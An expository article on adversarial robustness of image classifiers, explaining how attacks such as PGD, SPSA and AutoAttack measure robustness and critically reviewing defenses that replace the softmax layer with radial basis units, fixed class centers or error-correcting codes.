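# Replacing the softmax output layer to resist adversarial examples: radial basis functions, class-center losses and error-correcting codes

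## The softmax output layer and how adversarial robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nearly all of them end with a linear layer that gives each class a score and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that an attacker can change such a network's decision by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples, and researchers have been looking for classifiers that resist them ever since.

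Much of that work changed the training data or tried to clean the input. A smaller line of work replaced the linear layer and softmax at the end of the network, which its proponents suspected were part of the problem. The replacements were units that respond to the distance from a prototype, class centers that the designer sets far apart before training, or bit strings borrowed from coding theory. Papers on these methods reported large gains in robustness. Judging those gains requires knowing what the standard output layer computes and how researchers measure robustness, since many published measurements in this field have turned out to be wrong.

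### From features to probabilities

It is convenient to cut a classifier in two. The first part, by far the larger, takes the input $x$ and computes a vector $z = Z(x)$, the features. The second part is the output layer, or head, which turns the features into one real-valued score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores that go into the softmax are the logits. In the ordinary head the logit of class $k$ is $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where training sets the weight vector $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$. Softmax then computes

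$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which makes every value positive and the sum equal to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is near zero when the network puts almost all probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Suppose a network with three classes maps a picture of a cat to the features $z = (2, 1)$. If the weight vectors are $(1, 0)$ for cat, $(0, 1)$ for dog and $(-1, 2)$ for truck, with no offsets, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy is 0.41.

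If we multiply all three logits by ten, the model still predicts cat, as it would for every picture it labeled cat before. But the probability of cat is now 0.99995 and the loss is about 0.00005. The decision depends only on the order of the logits, while the loss also depends on their scale. This difference has made several evaluations of defenses misleading.

### The attacker and the perturbation bound

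*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example: for an input $x$ with true label $y$, it is an input $x'$ close to $x$ that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular one.

For images, "close" is most commonly measured by the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the cap on that change. The attacker may change every pixel, each by up to $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack and bound. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

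Most of the literature assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies this assumption by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual bound is 8 of those levels, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound has to be small enough that the true label stays the same, but the choice of 8 is otherwise mostly habit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it for a network that became the common reference point, and later papers kept it so that their results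 would be comparable. Some papers round it to 0.031, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes as 8/256. The difference between 0.031 and 8/255 is about a tenth of one level.

Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can distinguish ten classes whose images are all identical, so true accuracy under this attack cannot exceed 10% on a balanced test set.

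### Projected gradient descent and its loss

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, far too many for an attacker to try all combinations. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which picks a loss $L$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient at each pixel indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection then clips the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to valid pixel values. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. More steps generally make the attack stronger. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% after one large step, 50.0% after seven steps of size 2, and 45.8%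 after twenty such steps.

Gradient ascent can end on a poor local peak, so attackers also run it from several random starting points within the bound and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. For the same group's network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, twenty restarts of a 100-step attack lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

All of this requires a suitable loss, which Tramèr and colleagues say must meet two conditions. It must be easy to optimize, which for PGD means that its gradient must be usable. It must also be consistent, meaning that a higher value corresponds to a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimizer can return an input that the network classifies correctly.

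Cross-entropy can fail both criteria. To see how it fails consistency, suppose an attacker can reach two points in a three-class problem. At the first, the model assigns probability 0.40 to the true class and 0.30 to each of the others, so the decision is right and the loss is 0.92. At the second, it assigns 0.45 to the true class and 0.55 and 0 to the others, so the decision is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore selects the first point, even though the model classifies it correctly.

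The trouble with gradients comes from the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x s_i,$$

and when $p_y$ is close to 1 every coefficient in it is close to 0. With the cat's logits multiplied by 100, the probabilities of dog and truck are around $10^{-44}$ and $10^{-87}$. The first is near the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold and the second is far below it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD achieved next to nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, was enough to make the attack work.

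The usual remedy is the margin loss, the best wrong logit minus the true logit:

$$L(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} s_i - s_y.$$

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is positive exactly when the classifier errs, and its gradient does not pass through the softmax. For a cat image with a logit of 2 for "cat" and 1 for the closest wrong class, the loss is 1 − 2 = −1. The idea goes back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which compared seven objectives for finding the smallest successful perturbation. A margin on the logits did best, and cross-entropy, then the most popular choice, did worst.

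That ranking does not always hold. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but cross-entropy was stronger in some cases, so it is sensible to run both.

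### One wrong class at a time

Attacks that use the margin loss can also fail, because they move the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Moving the input to the right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to beat the true class within the bound. Moving it to the left makes class 2 win. A run that starts in the right half moves toward class 1 and stops at the edge of the bound, where the input is still correctly classified. The attack succeeds half the time with one random start and in $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ of cases with two.

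A multi-targeted attack does not depend on luck. It runs once per wrong class $t$, each time with the simpler loss $s_t - s_y$, and succeeds if any run does. In the example, two runs are always enough. Gowal and colleagues prove that the method finds the best possible attack for a fully linear classifier and a convex set of allowed inputs. When they drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the attackable inputs, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could be reached. There is no such proof for deep networks, and ordinary PGD does better in some constructed cases.

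### Gradient masking

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the bound or the attack missed it. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applied the term to a whole family of defenses. It also described a way around gradient masking, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on the defended network.

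Masking is common and often unintentional. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference and concluded that seven relied on it. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

One way to look for masking is to attack without gradients at all. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned into an attack, works as follows:

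1. Draw a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1.
2. Evaluate the loss at $x + \delta v$ and at $x - \delta v$, for a small $\delta$.
3. Divide the difference by $2\delta$ and multiply by $v$, which gives a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average many such estimates, take a step, and project back to within the bound.

Each gradient estimate takes two evaluations regardless of image size (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), whereas estimating the gradient pixel by pixel would take 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The estimate is noisy, but it reflects how the loss changes over a finite distance. The exact gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighborhood, where the loss can be flat or misleading. Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that cleans the image before classification, from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10.

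A gradient attack should normally lower accuracy more than a gradient-free attack such as SPSA, because it has more information. If the gradient-free attack does better, the gradients may be unreliable. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports the expected pattern, in which a network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. Croce and Hein found the reverse in a network with an activation function built to disrupt gradients, which kept 32% to 40% accuracy under their two PGD variants but only about 20% under a random search.

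Another warning sign is accuracy that stays high at very large bounds. By the grey-image argument, a ten-class defense's true accuracy can't exceed 10% once the bound passes 0.5, so if it still scores 40% there, the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or when random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Passing all of these checks does not prove that a defense is sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defenses would probably satisfy their entire checklist.

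### Adaptive attacks, adversarial training and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack, which someone designs with full knowledge of a defense in order to defeat it, may settle what the checks cannot. The attacker may choose a loss that suits the defense or replace a component that blocks the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, including a class-center loss and an error-correcting code, even though nearly all had already come with some adaptive evaluation. They insist that nobody can automate this work, because no single strategy would have been enough for all the defenses.

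Adversarial training has held up much better. It generates adversarial examples during training, usually with PGD, and trains the network to classify them correctly. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$, the loss at the worst allowed perturbation. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and, as already mentioned, 45.8% under attack. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the publicly released version to 44.03%. Accuracy fell by only a couple of points under much stronger attacks, as one would hope of a real defense, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

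Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, so the field also needed a fixed test that anyone can run. The most widely used is AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein. It consists of four attacks with settings that the user does not touch:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves whenever progress stalls.
- The same algorithm on a targeted version of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, run toward nine wrong classes.
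- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, also toward nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, with 5,000 queries.

The untargeted DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by ten or a thousand doesn't change it. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This matters because any one attack can overestimate robust accuracy. Compared with the best of the four on the same model, the cross-entropy attack overestimated it by up to 89 percentage points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59, but the DLR attack by less than 12. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 models the difference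 exceeded ten points.

AutoAttack remains in general use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness. But Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test, and according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists the best known accuracy of each defense next to its AutoAttack result.

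### What the redesigned output layers have in common

AutoAttack expects a vector of class scores, and an unusual output layer may not supply one in the expected form. The three redesigns are less exotic than they look, however. Each compares the network's output $u$ with one target $t_k$ per class and picks the class whose target matches best:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \, d(u, t_k).$$

For radial basis function (RBF) units, $d$ is a distance to a center. The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss pulls the features toward a center that the designer has fixed for each class. With error-correcting output codes (ECOC), the target is a codeword and the network predicts its bits. The ordinary linear head also nearly fits the description, with the learned weight vector as the target and the inner product as the measure of match.

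An attacker can therefore treat the negative distances $-d(u, t_k)$ as logits, using a smooth substitute for $d$ where it counts differing bits. The margin loss and the multi-targeted attack then apply to all three designs without a softmax.

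## The case for radial basis function outputs

A softmax layer gives class $k$ the linear score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$, which keeps growing as the features $z$ move along $w_k$. The softmax probability therefore approaches 1 even in regions with no training examples. The output of a radial basis function (RBF) unit depends only on the distance between the features and a center, so it falls toward zero in every direction away from that center. Proponents suspect that adversarial examples rely on the regions without training examples, and that a classifier confident only near its training data would be harder to fool.

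Suppose a network computes a single feature $z$, which is near −1 for typical cat images and near +1 for typical dog images. A linear head with weights −1 and 1 gives the logits $-z$ for cat and $z$ for dog. An RBF head has one unit per class, $\exp(-\tfrac12(z+1)^2)$ for cat and $\exp(-\tfrac12(z-1)^2)$ for dog.

| Feature $z$ | Dog probability, linear head with softmax | Dog unit | Cat unit |
|---|---|---|---|
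| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |

A value of 10 is far from anything in the training data. The linear head still gives "dog" a probability close to 1 there, while both RBF units output values close to 0, which a designer can interpret as "neither".

That only works if the outputs are not normalized. If we divide the dog unit by the sum of the two units, we get $1/(1+e^{-2z})$, exactly the probability from the linear head. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, show that in general, Gaussian units of equal width, one centered on each standard basis vector, become the ordinary softmax when scaled to sum to one. Using distances therefore helps only if the outputs stay unnormalized or the classifier has an explicit way to return no class.

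### LeNet-5 and the linear explanation

LeNet-5, the character recognizer that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, already ended in RBF units. According to *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018), the last layer computed the squared Euclidean distance between the features and one parameter vector per class, and the network chose the class with the smallest distance. In one version, the designers fixed these vectors before training. Each was a small picture of the character with pixels of +1 and −1, so LeNet-5 was an early example of both fixed class centers and binary codewords.

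In another version, training moved the parameter vectors too. The loss for one image was then

$$d_y + \log\Big(e^{-\lambda} + \sum_j e^{-d_j}\Big),$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. Without the logarithm, training could reach a low loss by collapsing all the parameter vectors onto one point. The constant $e^{-\lambda}$ acts as an extra class at a fixed distance $\lambda$, for inputs that belong to none of the others.

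LeNet-5 needed careful training because it used saturating activation functions, whose gradients vanish at large values. Its designers scaled these functions so that +1 and −1 fell where the curve bends most. Simard and colleagues later replaced the RBF layer with a softmax and cross-entropy, and reported slightly better accuracy and faster training. RBF outputs then nearly disappeared from deep learning.

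Interest in radial basis functions revived when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linearity causes adversarial examples. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, a linear score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $m = 0.05$, the score changes by 9.8, although no pixel changes by more than a quarter of its range.

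They used the same reasoning to derive a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the loss gradient. They ran it on several MNIST classifiers with $\epsilon = 0.25$. They also fed some of the models 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence on those errors | Error on noise |
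|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Maxout network, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% | not given |

(A maxout network is a deep network built from piecewise linear units.) The RBF network's confidence averaged 60.6% on clean digits, so its drop to 1.2% is a strong sign that something is wrong with the input.

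The table provides strong evidence, for a small experiment, that RBF networks have low confidence on strange inputs. It provides much less support for the claim that they label attacked inputs correctly, since the RBF network still mislabeled more than half of the attacked digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", but explain that they mean the networks have low confidence when fooled. Adversarial training, by contrast, leads to far fewer wrong labels but high confidence in the ones that remain.

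They also acknowledged that an RBF unit that compares raw pixels with a template isn't invariant to any significant transformation of the image, so it generalizes poorly. They tried a variety of models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, which could learn better features than raw pixels. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error on its training set.

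### Deep-RBF networks

Habib Zadeh and colleagues set out to solve this training problem. They keep an ordinary convolutional network as the feature extractor and change only the output layer. For each class $k$ it computes

$$d_k(z) = \|A_k^\top z + b_k\|_p^p,$$

where training sets the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$. The symbol on the right means the sum of the absolute values of the entries, each raised to the power $p$. The classifier picks the class with the smallest $d_k$.

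For $p = 2$ this is a Mahalanobis distance, the distance that statisticians use when a cluster of points is wider in some directions than in others. Set $b_k = -A_k^\top \mu_k$, and the formula becomes

$$d_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top A_k A_k^\top (z - \mu_k).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the center and $A_k A_k^\top$ replaces the inverse covariance matrix. For example, if $A_k$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, and the features lie one unit from the center along each axis, the distance is $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$ for $p = 2$ and $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$ for $p = 1$. Moving away from the center along the first axis therefore increases the distance far more than moving equally far along the second.

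The features in the experiments had ten dimensions, but the attacked networks used an $A_k$ with only two columns for each class. The equation $A_k^\top z + b_k = 0$ therefore holds on an eight-dimensional plane. Features can move any distance along that plane while $d_k$ stays at zero, so the accepted region is not the small closed neighborhood that the argument for RBF units depends on. A square, invertible $A_k$ would give each class a true center, but clean accuracy was about 0.8 points lower with the identity matrix.

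The training loss for one image is

$$d_y + \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0, \lambda - d_j).$$

The loss pulls the features toward the true class and pushes them away from each wrong class until they are at least $\lambda$ away from it. If the distance to the true class is 1, the distances to two wrong classes are 12 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 10, the loss is $1 + 0 + 6 = 7$. The loss uses the distances directly, without an exponential that could flatten the gradient, and the network also drops LeNet-5's saturating units. The paper reports that the vanishing-gradient problem no longer occurs. On MNIST, its best network with this loss reached 99.22% accuracy, against 99.06% for the same feature extractor with a softmax.

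After training, they add a threshold $T$, and the classifier rejects any input whose smallest distance exceeds $T$. A lower threshold rejects more attacked images but also more clean ones, and they choose values that lower clean accuracy to 98% or 95%.

They then attacked the first 100 MNIST test images with Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, at its default settings. For each targeted attack, they tried all nine wrong classes in turn. The table gives the average number of these classes per image for which the attack succeeded. The iterative attack repeats small gradient-sign steps, and the gradient attack steps along the gradient itself.

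| Network | FGSM | Iterative attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Softmax, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Deep-RBF, 98% clean accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Deep-RBF, trained with noise, 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Deep-RBF, trained with noise, 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

I would not read much robustness into the last row, although it looks excellent. Without noise in training, the iterative attack succeeded almost four times as often on the deep-RBF network as on the softmax network, though it needed a larger distortion (0.175 against 0.050, as a root mean square over the pixels). The distortion was also not held fixed, so the counts cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a given bound. The iterative attack was also weak, since it reached only about one target in nine on an undefended network.

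Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran L-BFGS, a slower attack that uses a general-purpose optimizer to search for a small perturbation. They found it more potent than the other attacks, and it often reached its target. It needed a distortion of 0.072 against the noise-free deep-RBF network at 98%, compared with 0.049 against softmax. The gap was proportionally narrower when measured by the largest change to any pixel, at 0.339 for deep-RBF and 0.305 for softmax. Training with noise widened that gap to 0.737 against 0.538, and some of the resulting images began to look like the target digit even to a person, as one would hope with a robust classifier.

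However, the average distortion fell from 0.072 to 0.063 when the threshold was lowered from the 98% setting to the 95% setting, which suggests that L-BFGS was missing smaller perturbations. Lowering the threshold makes the same network stricter, so any image that fools it at 95% also fools it at 98%, and the smallest successful perturbation can't shrink. Either the attack succeeded on fewer and easier images at 95%, or it had overlooked smaller perturbations at 98%.

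All the attacks in the paper work through the network's outputs instead of optimizing the distances directly. The reported ratios between clean and adversarial confidence reach $10^{135}$, and a loss built on probabilities can easily lose its gradient across such a range. An attacker could optimize the distances by minimizing $d_t - d_y$ for a wrong class $t$ while keeping $d_t$ below $T$, which requires only the margin loss and one extra term. The evaluation used only MNIST, and the paper lists CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as future work.

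### Radial units elsewhere in the network

Other researchers put radial units in different places. In 2018 Vidnerová and Neruda stacked an RBF network on top of a trained deep network. The same year de Alfaro proposed RBFI units, which measure distance by the largest weighted difference in any one coordinate. RBFI units were hard to train with their true derivatives, so he substituted artificial ones that made training easier.

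*A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, CVPR 2019) keeps the softmax. It adds a block of radial units after each convolutional layer, with learned centers, widths and a Mahalanobis-like distance, and appends the block's outputs to the ordinary features. The linear path from input to logits therefore remains, and any protection has to come from how the network learns to use the extra features.

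On MNIST with a bound of 0.3, their network kept 85.82% accuracy under FGSM and 78.87% under five steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. An ordinary network fell to 9.68% and 0.70%. To rule out gradient masking, they also ran the gradient-free attack SPSA, which lowered their network's accuracy to 70.92%, below its accuracy under either gradient attack. Gradient attacks are normally stronger than SPSA, as they were against the ordinary network, which kept 32% under SPSA and almost nothing under BIM. A ten-step gradient attack with momentum lowered the radial network's accuracy further, to 64.25%, so its gradients were still of some use to an attacker. But five steps were clearly too few to test the network's robustness, and ten may have been as well.

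In their chest X-ray tests, BIM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74% to zero, while the radial network kept 65%. The 65% is hard to interpret because the test set had 200 images in two classes, 107 of them negative, so a classifier that always predicts "negative" would score 53.5% under any attack.

### softRmax and the direction of the gradient

Wang and Loog changed less than anyone else. Their softRmax replaces the Gaussian in the normalized formula with an inverse square. If $u$ is the vector that the network's last linear layer computes, with one entry per class, and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, then

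$$p_i = \frac{\|u - e_i\|^{-2}}{\sum_k \|u - e_k\|^{-2}}.$$

Far from all the centers, the distances become nearly equal, so the probabilities approach a random guess of $1/k$ for each of the $k$ classes. Wang and Loog call this conservativeness. Their second reason to expect robustness is that training pulls $u$ toward vectors of length one. This keeps the weights from growing, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to widen the margin.

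Replacing softmax with softRmax, a one-line change, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10.39% to 44.25% under a ten-step BIM attack with a bound of 0.1. Neither network had adversarial training.

The cat-and-dog feature shows where such a gain can come from. With centers at −1 and +1, the inverse-square rule gives dog a probability of $(z+1)^2 / ((z+1)^2 + (z-1)^2)$, which is 1 at $z = 1$, 0.80 at $z = 3$ and 0.60 at $z = 10$. A dog image at $z = 1.5$ has a cross-entropy of 0.04. To have it classified as a cat, the attacker must move it left, past zero. But moving left first lowers the loss, which reaches zero at $z = 1$, while moving right raises it steadily toward 0.69. An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy therefore moves the image right, away from the boundary, and the label never changes. The margin loss on the squared distances equals $-4z$, so its gradient points left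 everywhere.

Wang and Loog describe this effect and count it as a source of robustness. They deny that it is gradient obfuscation because they reserve that term for unnecessarily rough loss surfaces, and theirs is smooth. Under the broader definition used here, it is still gradient masking, because the adversarial examples still exist and the gradient leads away from them. The loss is also inconsistent, since the attack can raise it indefinitely without getting any closer to an error.

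One of Wang and Loog's own experiments supports the same conclusion. Their average-sample attack perturbs an image by $\epsilon$ times the sign of the difference between the average image of the target class and that of the true class. It uses no gradient and does not depend on the particular image. On MNIST, averaged over the ten digits, softRmax kept 47.8% accuracy under this attack and 52.0% under the white-box gradient attack. For softmax, the gradient attack was much stronger, leaving 10.9% accuracy against 25.0% for the average-sample attack. I think the softRmax result shows that their gradient attack moved images in the wrong direction, though Wang and Loog take it as proof that the conservative tail protects the classifier.

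Ingendaa (2024), in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis that Loog supervised, repeated these experiments and added new ones. The gains mostly held up under white-box attacks and mostly vanished under black-box attacks. The clearest case is a targeted one-step attack on CIFAR-10:

| Output function | White-box accuracy | Accuracy with perturbations from a substitute network |
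|---|---|---|
| softmax | 12.30% | 44.09% |
| softRmax | 50.57% | 41.18% |

A white-box attacker could use the same substitute network, so true white-box accuracy can't exceed black-box accuracy, and the 50.57% white-box figure must be an overestimate. Robustness from better features should carry over to both settings, but here the advantage over softmax disappears when the attacker stops using softRmax's own gradient.

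A comparison of two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation gives a similar result. DeepFool follows gradients of the raw scores, which avoids the misleading tail, while the Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. On MNIST, DeepFool needed a perturbation about 27% larger for softRmax than for softmax, but the Boundary Attack needed one about 21% smaller for softRmax. Limited resources restricted the Boundary Attack to 500 images per dataset and ruled out running it on CIFAR-10, and the thesis's two measures of perturbation size sometimes disagree.

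Ingendaa rejects gradient obfuscation as the explanation for softRmax's robustness, citing mainly a longer BIM attack on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.1. After fifty steps, softRmax kept 26.28% accuracy and softmax 0.57%. This shows that softRmax makes cross-entropy attacks harder. But softRmax had kept 50.97% after ten steps, so the longer attack removed almost half of its apparent robustness, and it still used the loss that pushes images into the tail. Ingendaa also failed to reproduce one of the original gains. Under ten-step BIM on MNIST at the same bound, softmax kept 92.25% and softRmax only 59.32%.

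### Multi-layer RBF networks

More recent work on RBF outputs has concentrated on out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs that resemble none of the training classes. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) stacks several RBF layers, either as a complete classifier or as a head on a pretrained feature extractor. Each layer computes how close its input is to a set of learned centers and outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one per center. An input far from every center should produce the zero vector. The last layer has one RBF unit per class, and training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so the network can reject all of them.

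Ordinary training prevents radial basis function outputs from working as intended. The network learns centers for all classes but one and maps the remaining class to the zero vector. The last layers then place a center at zero, which labels that class correctly. The network classifies the training classes accurately, but it also maps every strange input to zero and assigns it to the remaining class with high confidence. On a toy problem with four classes, the network assigned points far from all the data to the blue class with very high confidence.

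Khanna and colleagues fix this with what they call a depression mechanism. Each layer passes on a second number,

$$\mathrm{dep}_\ell = \max_c s_c \times \min(1.05 \times \mathrm{dep}_{\ell-1},\ 1),$$

where $s_c$ is the response of center $c$ in layer $\ell$. The next layer multiplies its responses by this number, with the same small allowance for recovery. If the strongest response in one layer is 0.01, the responses in the next shrink to about a hundredth of their size, and later layers can recover by at most 5% each.

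In Khanna and colleagues' first tests, training also undermined this change by making at least one center per layer so wide that it responded to everything. They therefore multiply each response by the center's inverse width relative to its starting value, which penalizes wide centers. With both changes, they report results competitive with common detection methods, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and features from CLIP, a large pretrained vision model. So radial units in a deep network don't automatically give low confidence on strange inputs, even though that is the best-supported claim for them.

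### Why low confidence does not keep the label correct

A classifier can have low confidence everywhere far from its data and still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose an attacker raises $z$ for a cat image from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. The linear head and the RBF head both switch to dog at zero, so both misclassify the image. The RBF head's dog unit outputs 0.73 and its cat unit 0.49. Both outputs are well above zero because the features lie between the two centers, where many legitimate images may also lie.

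If the attacker can raise $z$ by 2, a typical cat at −1 lands exactly on the dog center, and the RBF head gives the wrong answer with the highest confidence it can produce. The feature extractor $Z$ determines whether a small change to the pixels can move the features that far. The output layer's formula doesn't limit this movement, because it uses distance in feature space, while the attacker's bound applies to pixels.

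Habib Zadeh and colleagues, who support RBF outputs, concede that some inputs the network should reject may map to accepted regions of feature space, though they consider this uncommon. Khanna and colleagues criticize earlier networks with a single RBF layer at the end on similar grounds, since the linear layers before it can map dissimilar inputs to nearby features. An attacker searches for these exceptions, even if they are uncommon among inputs that nobody chose deliberately. A rejection threshold can turn some wrong labels into refusals, if it still works against an attacker who knows about it.

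Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise did not protect it from inputs chosen to fool it. A single gradient-sign step, starting from the same kind of noise, fooled it again.

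## The case for fixed, well-separated class centers

RBF output layers change how a network turns features into a decision but do little to control where it places those features. Proponents of class centers instead change the training loss so that each class's features form a small cluster far from the others. If this works, an attacker should have to move the features a long way to change the label.

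Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that the softmax cross-entropy loss scatters the features, and replace it with the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, the squared distance between an image's features and a fixed center for its class. Their argument that cross-entropy does not produce compact clusters is mostly algebra, but their claim that compact clusters resist attack is a conjecture that depends on experiments.

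### Softmax scores as distances

An ordinary linear head already compares features with class centers. Expanding a square gives

$$\|z - \tfrac12 w_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - w_k \cdot z + \tfrac14\|w_k\|^2,$$

and therefore

$$w_k \cdot z + b_k = -\|z - \tfrac12 w_k\|^2 + \big(b_k + \tfrac14\|w_k\|^2\big) + \|z\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a negative squared distance to the center $\tfrac12 w_k$, plus a bias for the class.

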